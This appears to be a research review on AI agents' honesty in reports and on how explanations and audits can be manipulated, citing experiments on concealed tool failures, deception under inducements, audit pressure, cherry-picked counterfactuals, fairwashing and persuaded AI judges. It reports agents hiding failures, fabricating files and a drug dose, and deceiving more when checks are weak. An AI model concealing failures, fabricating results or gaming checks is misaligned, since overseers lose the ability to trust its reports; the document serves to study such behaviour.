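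The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, then broke something that each task needed. They gave the tasks to 11 models, and GPT-5 judged whether the models' reports disclosed the problem.

| What went wrong | What the researchers counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader was disabled | No report of the failure | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) | 62.5% |
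| The file did not contain the answer | No report that information was missing | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Silent use of the other file | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) | 53.6% |
| There was no tool for downloading a file | No report of the failure | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) | 72.1% |
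| The file to download did not exist | No report of the failure | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) | 60.7% |

Some agents fabricated information as well as omitting it. When the file they were meant to download did not exist, they wrote a substitute and presented it as the real one in 45% of cases on average. In another task, an agent's log recorded that it had found no dose for the blood thinner Xarelto, and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. GPT-5 also often created files, but it labelled them as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest.

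Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. An agent that follows this instruction has nowhere to mention a broken tool, so part of the measured deception may be literal obedience. Guo's team tested this by removing the format requirement for three of the worst-performing models. The share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Such format requirements are ordinary, and many banks and hospitals will want them because software has to process the answers.

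Guo and colleagues also told agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything abnormal. On file-reading tasks, this reduced the rate of concealment from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The reductions are substantial for one added instruction, but the researchers call them limited, and a superior could hardly rely on an agent that still conceals a quarter of its failures.

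The superior in the experiment was the user, and the researchers did not compare users with colleagues or subordinates, so the experiment doesn't show that agents deceive superiors in particular. The researchers think that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat a brief error message as a glitch they can work around. Neither cause involves rank, so if the researchers are right, agents would mislead a subordinate just as readily.

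### Pressure, rewards and weak checks

In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the circumstances in which an agent reports by writing 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional fields. The two tasks in a pair have the same facts, but one adds an inducement to deceive. The inducement may be pressure, as when an editor warns that missing a deadline could lead to the agent's replacement, or an incentive, such as a better ranking. It may also be an opportunity, as when a system checks only that attachments are present and accepts the agent's account of its review, or a conflict, as when a department wants the agent to correct a claim assessment but keep the original conclusion.

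All nine models tested, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, deceived more often with the inducement in all three kinds of task. The average increase was 41.64 percentage points.

| Kind of task | Average deception rate, neutral version | Average deception rate, with inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% |
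| Long projects with progress reports | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Good behaviour in the neutral version did not reliably predict good behaviour under inducement. In the long projects, Grok 4.5's rate of bad behaviour rose from 3.1% in the neutral version to 99.6% under inducement. Claude Fable 5 judged the responses, and its verdicts matched the combined judgement of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

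Threats had less effect than research on anxious employees might suggest. In the tasks with tools, pressure produced the lowest deception rates of the four inducements in seven of the nine models, and incentives produced the highest in eight. Weak checks increased deception in every model.

Adding more inducements to deceive can reduce deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57%. The researchers suspect that the accumulated inducements make the impropriety easy for the model to detect. They tested only one model and one order, so the result may not generalize, but it suggests that a routine incentive could cause more deception than a crude attempt at manipulation.

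The average of 41.64 points combines four inducements, some of which involve no superior, so it does not measure the effect of a superior's authority. In the claim assessment example, the department's demand to preserve the conclusion is also close to an instruction to misreport.

### An audit partner, a peer and a client

Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, compared people of different rank directly. Nine models acted for a senior associate on the audit of an invented manufacturer. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, but the audit team expected it to need $1.95 million. Management attributed the gap to two customers with payment plans, each accounting for $550,000, but produced documents for only one, so the evidence supported an estimate of $1.4 million.

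The models reached the supported figure in 371 of 432 trials across six such cases. Each model then received a message from the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate or the client's chief financial officer (CFO), who called the figure too high or too low without offering evidence and asked the model to reconsider. A control message contained only a request to confirm or revise the figure. The table gives the results for the six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the most capable of which were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

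| Who disputed the estimate | Lowered it when told it was too high | Raised it when told it was too low |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 2.2% | 24.5% |
| Fellow associate | 1.5% | 18.9% |
| Client's CFO | 0% | 4.4% |
| Nobody (control) | 0% lowered it | 3.7% raised it |

The most important result for an auditor is that the CFO's request for a lower figure almost never succeeded, working in 2 of 371 trials across all nine models. Clients usually want a lower figure because setting aside less money raises reported profit. Human auditors were more easily swayed in the experiments that Wang reviews. Pressure from clients reduced the corrections they proposed, and a partner's instruction affected the balance they approved for a misstated account.

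Rank inside the firm mattered mostly when the partner or associate asked for more caution. Two of the three smaller open models were much more compliant. Google's Gemma 4 lowered its estimate for the partner in all 38 trials and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 in 43 of 48, although the partner gave neither any evidence.

In some trials, the partner or CFO also hinted at a career benefit for the associate. The partner mentioned a coming round of promotions, and the CFO mentioned a vacancy at the client. To separate the effect of the hint from that of a longer message, Wang compared these messages with ones that instead added a harmless remark about a meeting or an office move. The models gave way in 52 of 1,484 trials with the hint and in 194 of 1,484 with the harmless remark. When the CFO hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials. When the partner hinted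 at promotion, the three GPT-6 models did so in 72% of trials, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

Wang thinks models behave alike where professional rules are clear, such as those on job offers from clients, and differ where the rules leave room for judgement. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. The requests were also mild, and none named a figure or gave an order.

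Wang measured changes in the estimate, but not whether the accompanying reasons were faithful. A model that raised its figure for the partner might have explained the change honestly or invented an accounting reason for it. The challenger also gave an opinion each time, so the experiment can't show how a model would write for a partner who hadn't given one.

### Instructions to find fault or find promise

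The way superiors ask for a report can also influence what it says. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave an unnamed model summaries of invented studies and asked what the results showed. One study had found a real effect. In another, the length of the responses explained an apparent effect. A third had found no effect with a sample large enough to detect one, and a fourth had found none with a sample too small to settle the question.

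The researchers paired each summary with each of four requests, which asked for a neutral description, complete honesty, brutal criticism or the strongest positive case. They collected 30 responses to each of the 16 combinations, 480 in all, and had a language model compare the responses with the correct interpretation.

| Study | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Strongest positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
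| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Effect explained by response length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No effect, small sample | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of responses that misstated the study's findings. When criticism was demanded, the model cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing details such as the sample size or suspiciously uniform results. These details came from the summary, but they didn't justify the conclusion.

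In the cases behind the 100% figure, the model had to make the strongest case for the small study. It usually declined to claim an effect, but it overstated the study as good evidence that there was no effect, when the sample was too small to show that either. The request had been for good news, so this overstatement was not flattery.

Nine of the 16 combinations produced no misstatements, including all four involving the study with the misleading effect. Balani and Panda infer that pressure changes a model's conclusions mainly where the data leave room for interpretation. They compare this with work by Asher and colleagues, who had two coding agents analyse published studies with little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, but searched for them when the request was presented as a way of exploring uncertainty.

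Tone changed more easily than content. When asked for the strongest case about the large study without an effect, the model stated the finding correctly every time, but the judge found that the tone was not neutral in 90% of responses. The measurement is less clear where the content also changed. The researchers defined a "tone-only" shift as one where the conclusion is still essentially correct, yet the judge gave that label to all 30 critical responses about the real effect, though it had also marked 29 of them as factually wrong.

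The demand for criticism was an instruction to look only for weaknesses, so anyone who gives it should expect a one-sided answer. A later reader who hasn't seen the instruction is more likely to be misled. If a head of credit asked for the strongest case for a refusal and passed the answer to a regulator without the instruction, the regulator could mistake advocacy for a report of how the AI reached its decision.

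### An experiment that compares readers

No published experiment seems to keep an AI system's decision fixed and vary only the named reader of its explanation. Wang cites one that comes close, in which models reporting to an executive recommended cutting investment more often when the executive's bonus depended on current earnings. But the recommendation itself changed in that experiment, so the decision was not fixed. Studies in which people describe the same person to different listeners are closer in design, and a similar experiment with language models would be cheap to run.

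The bank in the loan case could run this experiment. The credit officer would first collect files in which changing the postcode reverses the model's recommendation. The officer would then keep the model's original recommendation and reasoning trace fixed, and have the model write several memos about each file from them. The instructions would differ only in the line that names the reader, who might be the head of credit, a regulator, a judge, or a colleague with the same training as the head of credit but no say over the loan. The colleague is the most useful comparison, because a developer or an applicant would differ from the head of credit in knowledge as well as power.

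The decision must be kept the same for every reader, because a prompt can change both what a model does and how it justifies itself. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) found this in *Follow the Norm*, where the instructions given to three small models facing moral dilemmas could suppress or bring out self-interested reasons for harmful choices. If the bank let its model decide again for each reader, a different memo might faithfully report a different decision.

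For each reader *r*, let *m(r)* be the share of memos that disclose the postcode's role. The effect of the head of credit's authority is then:

*m(colleague) − m(head of credit)*

A positive result would mean that the model discloses less to the person with power. The greeting and any titles should be removed from each memo before the counting, so that the people doing it don't know which reader the memo was for.

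The wording of the instructions could also cause a difference between two memos. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) kept the facts of customers' complaints constant and varied the writing style. Rewording a complaint often changed the sum of money it led to, and little of this variation came from the kind of person the style suggested. The bank should therefore phrase each reader's line in several ways and generate several memos from each phrasing. A difference between readers would count only if it was clearly larger than the differences between phrasings for the same reader. Distinguishing a disclosure rate of 60% from one of 50% would take roughly 390 independent memos for each reader, by the usual statistical standards.

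Some differences between the memos would be acceptable. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), staff at centres that monitor computer security wanted reports with a clear and persuasive conclusion, in terms suited to the recipient's level of understanding. A judge may need a definition that a banker doesn't. The count should therefore be based only on whether each memo discloses the postcode, not on its vocabulary. Every memo should also have the same word limit, so that none omits the postcode because it had less space.

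Two additions would connect the experiment to the older research. The instructions could state the reader's opinion in only some trials, for instance that the head of credit dislikes refusals based on postcodes. They could also mention in some trials that the reader can rerun the application. If the model behaves like the senders in Grossman's and Milgrom's theory, it should disclose more to a reader who can check.

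The bank could test the effect of timing separately by telling the model who the reader is before it makes its recommendation. This might change some recommendations, so the officer would have to repeat the postcode test on each file before judging whether its memo was faithful.

If the model disclosed the postcode equally rarely to everyone, its omissions would not depend on the reader's rank, and hiding the reader's identity from it would not help. If it disclosed the postcode more often to the colleague, the head of credit could ask for the memo the model writes for the colleague.

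## Choosing the most convenient of several true explanations

Suppose the credit officer's tests show that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had either a different postcode or smaller debts. The bank has two true explanations and can choose which to send. An applicant who receives the one about debts has been told nothing false and has no reason to suspect that there was another.

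*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case. Alice asks a lender, Bob, why he refused her a loan. He tells her that his model would have accepted her with €10,000 more in income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds, so the explanation was useful as well as accurate. But the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change the fewest features, and by that standard he should have given her this one.

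Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from contestability, which gives the person grounds to demand that an institution revoke a past decision. Recourse depends on things people can change, such as their income, while a challenge often depends on things they can't, such as race or age, so one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. In their example, an employer's model would have accepted Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. They think he should be able to challenge the decision on the ground of race even if the extra year of experience is the smaller change, because nobody has a generally valid way to measure how small a change is.

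A company that gives the kind of counterfactual explanation suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* can still choose which data to mention.

### When the provider and the reader want different things

Having several explanations to choose from is often helpful. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting *cooperative* if everyone involved wants the most informative explanation, as when a company and a group of doctors develop a tool for detecting skin cancer. A setting is *adversarial* if the provider and the reader have opposed interests. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the customer may use its explanation to accuse it of discrimination. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

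1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and only correct explanations serve these purposes.
2. In an adversarial setting, the provider benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest.
3. Post-hoc methods allow many different answers, and nothing in the model or the data marks one of them as the correct one.
4. The provider chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and any comparison data, all of which affect the answer.
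5. The provider can therefore give an explanation that suits its interests, and an outsider can't show that it should have given another.

Bordt and colleagues support the third and fourth steps with experiments on public datasets. In one dataset, which describes German credit applicants by 20 features, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations under a common type of model. On another dataset, four methods, including SHAP and LIME, produced markedly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

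The choice of model also affected the explanation. Two diabetes models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction differently for each model. When two credit models made the same prediction for a typical German applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. A bank that chooses between two equally accurate models therefore also chooses between two sets of explanations, whether or not it intends to.

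Bordt and colleagues state the third step too strongly. They conclude that a complicated model has no "unique, true reason" for a decision, but this doesn't make all answers equally good. Anyone who can run the model can check whether a counterfactual is true. SHAP and LIME disagree partly because they measure different things, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiments do support a weaker claim, which is enough for the argument, that there are many true answers and the provider selects from them.

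Bordt and colleagues note that people have more reason to explain themselves accurately if they will deal with the same reader again and that reader can test what they say. A bank, for example, deals with its regulator repeatedly but may never hear from a refused applicant again.

### A measure named after the results

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank first by the provider's own criterion. In their example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender can choose from five counterfactual explanations.

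| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | – | – |
| Gender explanation | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Job explanation | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the lender's criterion is the fewest changes, the gender explanation is the best of the five. But the lender would rather not mention gender, and another common criterion favours the job explanation. Scaled distance puts every change on a comparable scale and combines the changes like the sides of a right triangle. Switching gender or job type counts as 1. The lender divides a change in income by €10,000 and a change in age by five years, because the five explanations and the original application span those ranges. The distances are then:

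gender explanation: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

job explanation: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

The lender can look at the results, announce that it uses scaled distance, and send the job explanation. An auditor who repeats the calculation will find that the lender followed its stated rule. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, because the lender has left out the criterion that governed its choice. Scaled distance is also easy to defend, because no two of the five explanations have the same distance, whereas counting changes leaves three of them tied at three.

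The job explanation has the smallest scaled distance by only 0.019, and that lead depends on two explanations nobody would choose. They rank fourth and fifth by distance, and both make the applicant 35, which extends the range for age to five years. Without them, the range would be two years, the job explanation's distance would rise to 1.12, and the gender explanation would have the smallest distance. A regulator who required lenders to use the explanation with the smallest scaled distance would therefore have to specify the scales too.

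The definition assumes that the provider's criterion is sound, and Hinns and colleagues do not try to settle which criteria are fair. If a lender decided in advance never to mention gender and kept to that rule, it would always give its top-ranked explanation and so would not be cherry-picking by its own criterion, but its customers would be as badly informed as if it were.

### What an auditor can detect

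How much an auditor can find out depends on what the provider discloses. Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The term *random seed* in the table means a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat them.

| Level of access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | The stated models, explanation methods and criterion, with code and seeds | Whether the explanations follow the stated procedure, but not whether the provider tried others and withheld them |
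| Partial procedural access | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the explanations are consistent with the parts disclosed |
| Explanations only | The explanations, perhaps pooled by several customers or by journalists | Almost nothing in practice |

There is an exception at the lowest level. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, which adds up points for each feature. If its explanations imply that it accepts women only above €50,000 and men only below that amount, something in its account is wrong, because no linear model can produce that pattern.

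To test an auditor with full access, the researchers simulated a provider and an auditor using a model that predicts from American census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The provider generated ten explanations for each person and avoided any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When the provider claimed to choose the closest explanation, the auditor reran the code and found that some were not the closest available. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy among the first ten people, but eight of the first 100 had received an explanation with more changes than necessary.

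A bigger sample would usually have exposed this provider. If 8% of cases show a discrepancy, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 43% of the time, but a sample of 50 will include none less than 2% of the time.

A larger sample helps an auditor less if they don't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change sensitive ones, using 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation program, and averaged each run over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the explanations that avoided sensitive features had fewer changes on average. The program stops at the first explanation that works, so a narrower search can sometimes reach a short one sooner. An auditor who looks for cherry-picking by searching for unusually poor explanations may therefore find that the cherry-picked ones look better than the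 rest. Switching explanation methods made a larger difference than changing the seed.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection is extremely limited in practice, even with full procedural access. An auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly has shown that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not that the provider ran the procedure only once or chose the procedure before seeing the results.

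Their finding is about detecting whether a lender selected a convenient explanation, not whether it discriminated. An auditor with full access to the model can test for discrimination by changing an applicant's sex and checking whether the decision changes. That test won't reveal how the lender chose its explanation, but most regulators care more about discrimination.

### Fairwashing

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced that term for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. The researchers studied explanations that use a stand-in, a short list of rules that imitates a complicated model. On the census records, the complicated model predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 13 percentage points. The researchers found a stand-in that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditor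 who studied the stand-in would think the model much fairer than it was.

Their results for a model that predicts reoffending were less convincing. The stand-in reduced the racial gap from 17 points to 8, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people, and an auditor might well notice the disagreements. Explaining decisions one at a time was easier. For each of 2,634 women in the census data whose income the model had predicted to be low, the researchers found rules that gave the same result and showed no gap between men and women similar to her.

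Unlike a cherry-picked counterfactual, a stand-in gets the model's decision wrong for some people. Only these errors can narrow the gap between groups, so an auditor should find out whom they affect. Hinns and colleagues describe an earlier detection method that compares a stand-in's accuracy across groups. They add that some differences are inevitable in any imperfect stand-in, and that no method can rule out fairwashing in general.

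Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), that such explanations can also fit people they were not designed for, and can even carry over to other models. A company could therefore prepare one for its current critics and reuse it to defend later decisions. The researchers expected this to make detection difficult.

Fairwashing can also use counterfactuals. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without adding that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured it. The applicant then has no evidence to contest the refusal.

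Recent attempts at detection have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated a known attack that makes explanations point to a harmless feature when a discriminatory one matters most. Its measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanations higher than the manipulated ones. But the manipulated explanations were false, and a measure that catches false explanations wouldn't necessarily flag the job explanation in the loan example, which is true.

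*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studied companies that give a supervisor data altered to look fairer. One common benchmark requires the disadvantaged group's success rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. On several datasets, samples altered enough to meet this benchmark were generally detected, though smaller improvements sometimes went undetected. On one dataset, manipulation went undetected in samples of 10% of the records but was detected in samples of 20%.

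### Fixed methods, simple models and direct tests

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that regulators could fix the explanation method in advance. The lender in the worked example could not switch from the fewest changes to scaled distance after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues favour this approach, and recommend that sectors such as banking agree on criteria, explanation methods and types of model, with random seeds declared beforehand. Bordt and colleagues object, correctly, that no choice is uniquely reasonable. But a standard need not be the only reasonable one to limit the provider's freedom, as long as someone else sets it. The greater danger is a badly chosen standard, which could make every bank omit the same factor.

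Another reply is to replace complicated models with ones simple enough to read. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, though they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. One of their results suggests that simplicity doesn't reduce the number of counterfactuals. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a more complicated model with a similar error rate had none. A regulator can still read a simple model's whole rule instead of relying on the explanation the bank selects, which isn't possible when the bank uses a language model to assess applications.

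Bordt and colleagues recommend a third option, which is to test decisions directly, as the credit officer did on a small scale with the postcode. An examiner has to query the model even to check that an explanation has anything to do with it, and an examiner who can query the model can look for discrimination without reading the explanation. The examiner should design these tests, because a bank has no incentive to choose ones that would expose it.

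This is the best of the three replies, but it assumes that the examiner is testing the system that customers face. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, considered companies that answer an auditor differently from everyone else. The auditor has a separate set of cases with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the company gets too many of them wrong. They proved that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always appear both fair and honest, so the auditor has to keep this information private.

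Even then, companies in the experiments could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the audit to as many as 5,000 cases, some unfairness stayed hidden in three of the four settings they showed. In the fourth, where the task was easy and an honest model would make few errors, the hidden difference shrank towards zero.

A company might also pass an audit and then deploy a different model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness this could add if the new model has to agree with the old one only on the cases the auditor checked. Let *N* be the number of decisions that would widen the gap between two groups if the company reversed them, *B* the number of cases the auditor can check, and *s* the size of the larger group. Even against the best choice of cases, the company can widen the gap by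 at least:

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

Suppose a bank has 500 applications from each of two groups and approves half of each. It could widen the gap in approval rates by rejecting the 250 it approved in one group and approving the 250 it rejected in the other, so *N* is 500. If the auditor checks 100 of these cases, the bank can still create a gap of 400/500, or 80 percentage points.

A real bank would be unlikely to go that far. The calculation assumes the new model can treat every unchecked case in any way, but real models are less flexible. In the researchers' experiments, the gaps were well below the theoretical figures. With a simple model and data on reoffending, an audit of about 50 cases left very little room for manipulation. The calculation also assumes that the auditor never sees the deployed model. Repeated audits, or monitoring while the system is in use, would give the company less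 freedom.

### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose that people affected by a decision should be able to ask the model their own counterfactual questions, with help from a case worker. This would take the choice of explanation away from the provider. Kenji could ask whether the model would have accepted him if he were white, and the employer could not answer by citing experience.

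The number of questions would have to be limited, because outsiders could use a long series of answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. But a few questions may not be enough to rule out discrimination. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Even if each feature has only one alternative value, ruling out discrimination by race and sex therefore takes three questions, and ruling it out for five such features takes 31.

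Applicants may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss a man named Behm, whose application failed after a personality test. He knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised that it could have affected his score. A case worker who had seen similar complaints could suggest that he ask about this, but employing case workers costs money.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. An applicant's questions can't do that either, but someone contesting a single decision doesn't need to know whether the whole model is fair. Huang and Grote think one true counterfactual about race can be enough to demand that an institution revoke its decision.

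With a language model, the applicant would have to ask the same question more than once. Since the postcode's influence in the loan case is 60%, the applicant would miss its effect 40% of the time with one query and about 6% of the time with three.

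## What a reader can judge from the report alone

Unlike an applicant who can question the model, a regulator or judge who has only the loan memo has to take the bank's word for how the model decided. They can check whether the debts it cites match the applicant's file and whether debts of that size are a sensible reason to refuse a loan, and the memo passes both checks.

Suppose the model refuses a second applicant with identical debts, this time because of the debts alone, and writes the same memo word for word. Only one of the memos is faithful, but nobody could tell which from the text. Most experiments give readers the easier task of noticing when an AI's conclusion is wrong. A wrong conclusion often conflicts with other evidence the reader has, while a plausible reason that played no part in the decision may not conflict with anything.

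### An auditor that reads other agents' reports

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents handled the steps from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Each agent saw only the information available at its own step and then filed a report. An agent that noticed a problem could raise an alarm, name the step it suspected and describe what it had seen. In half the runs, Arslan planted a fault, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, at one of the first five steps. A different model, acting as auditor, had to name the step where the fault entered.

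The auditor worked from the agents' reports in some trials and from the raw records in others. In a third version, Arslan deleted only the clause in each report that named the suspected step.

| Model that ran the chain | Did any agent name the true source? | Auditor's accuracy from full reports | From reports without the clause | From raw records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
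| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

In 59.5% of runs, no GPT agent named the true source. The auditor found it in only 4.1% of those runs, although a random guess among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time. The auditor did worse than chance because it nearly always chose a step that some agent had suspected.

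When Arslan deleted the clause, the auditor's accuracy rose to 45.2%. The deletion added no information, so the auditor must already have had enough to do much better. Accuracy was still higher with the raw records, so the clause was only part of the problem.

Arslan originally registered a different hypothesis, that agents would be worse at raising alarms when their instructions described responsibility as shared, and that this effect would grow with the number of companies in the chain. Neither model's results supported it. Arslan had also planned to compare reports with raw records, but only descriptively, and had to change the form of the reports because the planned version didn't fit the system. The breakdown by whether the agents were right and the deletion of the clause were both exploratory. Later repetitions, with methods fixed in advance, make the effect of the deletion more credible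 than exploratory findings usually are.

### When it helps to hide the agents' conclusion

The deletion did harm when an agent had named the true source. With the GPT agents, it cut the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Whether to delete the clause therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong:

*change in accuracy = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(right) × loss when right*

For the GPT agents, the gain is 41.2 points and the loss is 14.7, both calculated before rounding. If such agents were wrong in 10% of cases, deleting the clause would reduce accuracy by 9.1 points (0.1 × 41.2 − 0.9 × 14.7). If they were wrong half the time, it would raise accuracy by about 13 points. The gains and losses balance when the share of wrong cases is:

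*14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) = 26%*

The same calculation for the Claude agents gives 25%, close to the 27% of runs in which they were wrong. The deletion should therefore have made almost no difference, and the auditor's overall accuracy did stay at about 63%. With the GPT agents, overall accuracy rose by 9.5 points, from 26% to 35.5%. The formula gives a rise of about 19 points at their error rate, so the overall figure must cover a different set of runs.

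Applying the formula requires knowing how often the agents are wrong. Arslan suggests estimating this from test cases with known answers, which works only if the test cases resemble the real ones.

The 26% threshold also depends on the setting. In a simulated software supply chain, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 47.7 and 61.1 points when the agents were wrong, with no clear loss when they were right. Deleting it also helped stronger auditors, but they weren't always more independent. When the GPT agents were wrong, GPT-5 scored 5% with the clause and 28.1% without it, well below the 45.2% that a smaller auditor had reached.

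Arslan also examined runs without any fault. When every agent stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody in 7,996 runs. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT agents and 62.6% with Claude agents, mostly because it was repeating the agents' suspicions. These agents had no incentive to mislead anyone. Agents that conceal failures, like those Guo and colleagues tested, could make an auditor's job harder.

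A bank could also separate observations from conclusions by sending the regulator the applicant's file without the sentence that blames the debts, so that the regulator can form a view before reading it. But unlike the raw records in the supply chain, which contained traces of the fault, a loan application doesn't show how the model used it, so the bank would also have to include the results of the postcode test.

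### Explanations that make AI judges less strict

Developers often use one AI system to judge another's answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 such judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied the text that came with it.

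| Text that came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| An argument using a persuasion technique | 29.9% | 12.6% |

With any of these explanations, the judges accepted more wrong answers and more correct ones. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to distinguish a judge that has become better at telling right from wrong from one that has merely become more lenient. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

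*discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)*

*strictness = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]*

Based on the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises discrimination from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers also calculated both measures for each judge and found the same pattern. The judges clearly became less strict, but the small improvement in discrimination could have been due to chance.

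Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the additional correct acceptances nearly made up for the additional mistakes. A manager who checked only an AI reviewer's overall accuracy would hardly notice that it was letting more errors through.

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats, but on average they were no more effective than a plain justification. An explanation can therefore persuade a judge even if nobody designed it to. The explanation did have to support the particular answer, since generic text made the judges slightly stricter and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

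Knowing the subject only partly protected the judges. On easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Instructing judges to answer the question first, or to decide conservatively, raised the average rejection rate for wrong answers, but the effect varied by model. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Anyone who uses an AI judge therefore has reason to test that model rather than rely on the average.

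### Lay readers

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an MIT experiment with 589 Americans. Participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason. The researchers made deceptive reasons by asking GPT-3, an early language model, to complete sentences such as "This is false because" after a true headline.

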